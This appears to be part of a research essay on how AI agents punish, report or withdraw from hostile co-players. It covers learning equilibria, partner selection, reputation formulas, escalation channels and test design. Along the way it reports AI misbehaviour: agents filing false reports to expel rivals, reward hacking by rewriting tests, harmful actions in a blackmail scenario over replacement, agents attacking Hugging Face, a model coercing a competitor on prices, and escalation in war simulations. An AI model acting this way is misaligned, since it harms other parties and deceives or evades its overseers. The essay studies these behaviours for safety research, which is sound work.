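A estimates that B gained 1 point and punishes it for one round. B has no record of an offence, so it counts A's punishment as cheating and punishes A in round 3, when A is cooperating again. A then punishes B again. Each punishment is proportionate to the offence that prompted it, but the two agents earn an average of 1 point a round instead of 2, as tit-for-tat players do after a mistake.

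With T at 1.5, A would have ignored the false alarm. But a real cheat could then defect once without being punished. The total also never falls while A is cooperating, so a second false alarm would trigger a punishment twice as long.

### When both sides keep learning

Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent finishes learning before it meets its co-player. *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a paper by Clifton and Riché from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, considers agents that keep learning afterwards. In their game, each owner chooses a learning rule for its agent and receives what the agent earns. Two rules form a learning equilibrium if neither owner could earn more in the long run by deploying a different one. An agreement between the owners can therefore cover how their agents will change as well as how they behave at first.

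In Clifton and Riché's version, each agent learns to maximise an agreed measure of welfare, such as the two agents' total reward. After every 20 steps, it checks whether its co-player is doing the same by comparing two explanations of the co-player's moves. One is that the co-player is learning to cooperate but sometimes experiments, and the other allows any behaviour. If the second fits clearly better, the agent spends the next 20 steps trying to minimise the co-player's reward. This punishment has a fixed length and aims for the greatest possible harm, so it is less proportionate than Lerer and Peysakhovich's.

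Clifton and Riché propose a remedy for feuds. An agent announces when it is punishing, and the other agent neither counts the punishment as an offence nor retaliates. In the example above, B would cooperate through round 2, and both agents would be cooperating again in round 3. But the remedy depends on honest announcements. An agent could defect forever by announcing a punishment in every round, unless somebody checked whether there had been an offence.

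The owners also have to choose how much evidence of cheating to require before an agent punishes it. Clifton and Riché tried several settings in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation brought −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 4,000 steps, two agents that required strong evidence averaged −1.11 each. Two that acted on weak evidence averaged −1.28 and −1.20, probably because they punished each other by mistake more often. But requiring strong evidence left an agent easier to exploit. An exploiter that cheated whenever it expected to go undetected averaged −0.98 against such an agent, which averaged −1.41. The same exploiter averaged −1.81 against an agent that acted on weak evidence.

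An owner who doesn't know which opponent to expect may therefore do best by being unpredictable. In the equilibrium that Clifton and Riché calculated, the first owner requires strong evidence 88% of the time and weak evidence the rest of the time. In longer games, the exploiter ended up cooperating whichever standard of evidence it faced.

Their method assumes two agents that know each other's rewards, and owners who have agreed on a measure of welfare. A hostile owner has no reason to agree and may lie about what its agent wants. Hammond and colleagues raise a similar objection to any scheme that requires all agents to use the same learning rule, since independent and self-interested developers are unlikely to adopt one.

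### Leaving, and choosing whom to deal with

An agent that can leave does not need to work out the right punishment. In the optional public goods game of Hauert and colleagues, the option to stay out also helps punishers, because groups shrink when defectors are common. A contributor gets back 0.6 points for each point it puts in when five players take part, but 1.5 when two do. In the smallest groups, a contributor therefore gets back more than it puts in, and punishers have few defectors to punish.

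When participation was optional and mutations were rare, the population consisted almost entirely of punishers 72% of the time. When everyone had to take part, it consisted of defectors almost all the time. If punishers also fined those who stayed out, the 72% fell to 40%. Rand and Nowak similarly found that cooperation fell back when players could punish anyone they liked. An operator who wants the benefits of exit therefore has to make sure that others cannot punish the agent for leaving.

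Learning agents can also discover the value of choosing partners. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of Q-learners on the prisoner's dilemma. With random partners, the agents soon defected all the time. When each could choose a partner after seeing everyone's last move, they went through four phases:

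1. They defected, because they had not yet learned whom to choose.
2. From about episode 2,500, they picked out partners that had cooperated and exploited them.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned to defect against exploiters, and exploitation fell.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most played tit-for-tat and cooperated with one another.

Partner choice did not replace retaliation here. A chosen agent could not refuse to play, so defecting was its only defence. But an agent that punished a defector looked like a defector itself to everyone choosing partners in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and earned the most, although their safety depended on the agents that did retaliate. Dasgupta and Musolesi's later reputation score gave agents credit for punishing defectors, which stopped them from being mistaken for defectors, but a chosen agent still could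 not refuse to play.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), these models can end a conversation in Anthropic's consumer chat service when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests and attempts to redirect the user have failed. Anthropic directs them not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of self-harm or of harming others. The company introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare, not as a defence against exploitation.

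When a Claude model ends an abusive conversation, the user can start a new chat at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so a mistaken exit does little harm but is also unlikely to deter anyone. The models seem slow to end conversations, at least in one informal trial. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to provoke a model into ending the conversation, but it kept chatting.

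### Reputation and reports

A victim that leaves protects only itself, but gossip can help the offender's next partner. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents write open-ended judgements of one another instead of giving scores. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises the result as showing that gossip can sustain cooperation in repeated donation games if agents read it before deciding how to act.

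Gossip can work outside a simulation only if offenders cannot come back under a new name. Shapira and colleagues note that in February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, with identity among its priorities. Anthropic observes that agents currently enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

Agents must also notice when an informant is lying. Anthropic tested this by having a model make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted true reports. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

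A platform can go further and expel agents that others report. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in simulations of advertising markets, chatbot markets, and a shared fishery. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Some of the bad agents were told to win at all costs, and others had been further trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code.

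At first, any report removed its target for good. In both markets, the agents with harmful training filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, most of these harmfully trained agents' reports were accurate, because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for the rest.

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check reports and tried several ways of dealing with false ones. Removing any agent that filed a false report worked well against agents explicitly told to abuse the system. But it also removed good agents that made honest mistakes, and in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random.

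Their most reliable method gave each reporter a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + kF),

where v is its number of valid reports and k is a penalty factor. F is 1 after one false report, 1 + 2 after two, 1 + 2 + 3 after three, and so on. A newcomer starts at 2/3, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check. With k = 3, one false report lowers its reputation to 1/3, so its next report triggers a check only if others accuse the same agent. It needs six valid reports to get back to 2/3. A second false report would instead lower its reputation to 1/6.

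This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. When an agent reports wrongly, the method gives its later reports less weight but never removes it for the error. But removal of an accused agent is permanent, whatever the offence, and the agent cannot appeal. Ye and Steinhardt tested only populations in which half the agents were bad. Where bad agents are rare, the same error rates would mean that good agents made up a larger share of those expelled.

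Letting language-model agents punish one another directly looks less promising. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish one another in a public goods game where each received 20 tokens a round. In people, this option raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. The agents punished the wrong targets, and cooperation did not rise. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with what it dealt out in the next, so the agents weren't taking revenge. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with rewards and punishments and one without, and found that models trained to reason at length tended to free-ride.

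### Someone to report to

An agent may also cause less harm if it can pass a problem to someone with the authority to fix it. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. The models could cheat by writing in the expected answers or altering the test files. In some runs, they had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

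| | No policy | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| **No reporting tool** | 23.6% cheated | 9.7% |
| **Reporting tool** | 15.0% | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the models solved about as many problems as before. The remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither. Agents almost never reported a fault and cheated in the same run.

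This is indirect evidence about hostile agents, because a faulty test is not an enemy. An earlier study by Gomez, which is closer to that case, added a reporting channel to the blackmail scenario in which a company plans to replace the model. Harmful actions across ten models fell from 38.7% to 1.2% of runs. Many newer models no longer need the channel in that scenario. *From 8B to frontier* reports that five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models took harmful actions in at most 1% of runs in similar tests, though DeepSeek V3.2 still took them often.

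Real agents have lacked such an outlet. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on an evaluation with impossible tasks. Gomez reports that OpenAI's review listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes.

A channel helps only if agents use it and someone answers in time. In ClashBench, agents that had reported a conflict left the decision to the user less than a fifth of the time. Ash asked for approval before destroying its email account, but it asked the stranger who had requested this. A channel therefore has to reach someone with authority over the matter, and that person needs protection from false reports like those Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed.

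### Controlling what the agent learns

Removing hostile partners from an agent's training does not guarantee good behaviour, since Lerer and Peysakhovich's learners came to exploit purely cooperative partners. It may also leave the agent vulnerable to cheats, as Opus 4.8's losses to simulated cheats suggest. A better training mixture would include partners who answer exploitation with limited punishment and then forgive. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents against a wide range of co-players, and suggest changing training data and methods to reduce vengefulness.

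Developers can stop updating a model's weights after deployment, but the agent may still change through its context, stored notes or new instructions. Users and companies also decide which agents to keep. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude stayed highly cooperative, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined, although no individual model was learning from reward. Developers will also be tempted to let their agents learn. An agent that doesn't adapt gives attackers a fixed target to study, and Hammond and colleagues expect adaptive agents to have a competitive advantage.

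Hostile users can then influence what the agent learns, and a few may be enough. If 5% of an agent's customers are hostile and contact it ten times as often as the others, they supply about 34% of its experience. An agent that learns one policy for everybody may then treat all its customers with suspicion. A patient adversary can also steer the agent deliberately, as the trained shapers did when they got simple learners to cooperate and gave little back.

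A developer could limit how much any one user's conversations influence the agent's training, and test an updated agent before releasing it. The agent's own experiments need limits too. Anastassacos and colleagues found that their agents could not reach cooperation if they experimented too little, but cooperated less overall if they experimented too much. After deployment, each experimental defection harms a real partner, which may retaliate.

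### Testing for escalation

A good test has to measure both how well an agent protects itself and how much harm it does in the process. An agent that never resists would score perfectly on restraint alone, and one that attacks everybody might score well on protection. A tester could vary three conditions:

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Share of hostile co-players | 1%, 10% or 50% |
| Who strikes first | The co-player attacks; a technical fault causes the same loss; nobody attacks, but the agent would gain by doing so |
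| Chance that a harmless act looks like an attack | 0%, 5% or 20% |

The first and last conditions need to vary together. Suppose an agent meets each co-player once, every hostile one attacks, and the agent punishes everything that looks like an attack. The share of its punishments that fall on harmless co-players would be:

| | 1% hostile | 10% hostile | 50% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 83% | 31% | 5% |
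| 20% false alarms | 95% | 64% | 17% |

A policy that looks accurate in a training population full of enemies could therefore punish mostly innocent parties in ordinary use.

The tester would then take four measurements. The first is the agent's losses, compared with those of an agent that does not respond. The second is proportionality, which is the loss the agent inflicts divided by the offender's gain. Under Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule this should be slightly above α, so a ratio of 20 would indicate escalation. The third is harm to bystanders, which the tester could measure by running an unrelated agent's work on the same machine and recording whether it survives. The fourth is how many rounds pass before both sides cooperate again, once the attacker has stopped or the agent has learned that there was no attack.

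Every scene should also include a peaceful option. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), each conflict includes a harmful action, a harmless alternative and the option to refuse. The harmful action requires identifiers that appear only in the agent's messages, so an agent that takes it must have opened the messages that explain why it is harmful. The model sometimes attempted the harmful action early, then refused. A score based only on the ending would miss these attempts, just as Mythos 5's 98% truce rate does not reflect the lockouts that came before the truces.

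### Deterrence or institutions

The first argument for letting agents retaliate is that an agent that never responds rewards those who cheat it. In the coin game, a co-player earned 41 points more by exploiting an unconditional cooperator than by cooperating with it. An agent can also respond at once, and can do so where no court or platform has authority. Hammond and colleagues add that the ability to commit to a response can help an agent resist threats, though an extortioner can abuse the same ability.

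But an agent that retaliates decides for itself whether it has been wronged, and it may be mistaken, as Anthropic's coding agents were when they took one another for saboteurs. Models may also escalate without much provocation. Hammond and colleagues cite simulations by Rivera and co-authors in which AI agents controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated in some form, even with peaceful options available. An institution can hear both sides before acting, and can spread the burden of punishing so that nobody gains by leaving it to others. But it may act too slowly to prevent a loss, and the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's work show that an offender can turn the institution against the victims.

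The evidence favours letting agents withhold cooperation but reserving the power to inflict losses for institutions. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that, outside simple games, the safe policy may be to stop dealing with a partner. An agent could stop trading with a cheat, revoke access it had granted, save the evidence and report the matter. If the agent is wrong, it can usually resume trading, but if it had deleted a rival's files, it might be unable to restore them. Human approval matters most where a mistake would be irreversible, and Hammond and colleagues point to US legislation requiring human oversight of decisions on nuclear strategy.

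This division works less well when the agent controls something others cannot get elsewhere. Opus 4.7 used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, which required no threat beyond withholding goods. An operator would need to limit such refusals too, for example by requiring a person's approval before the agent cuts off anyone who has no other supplier.
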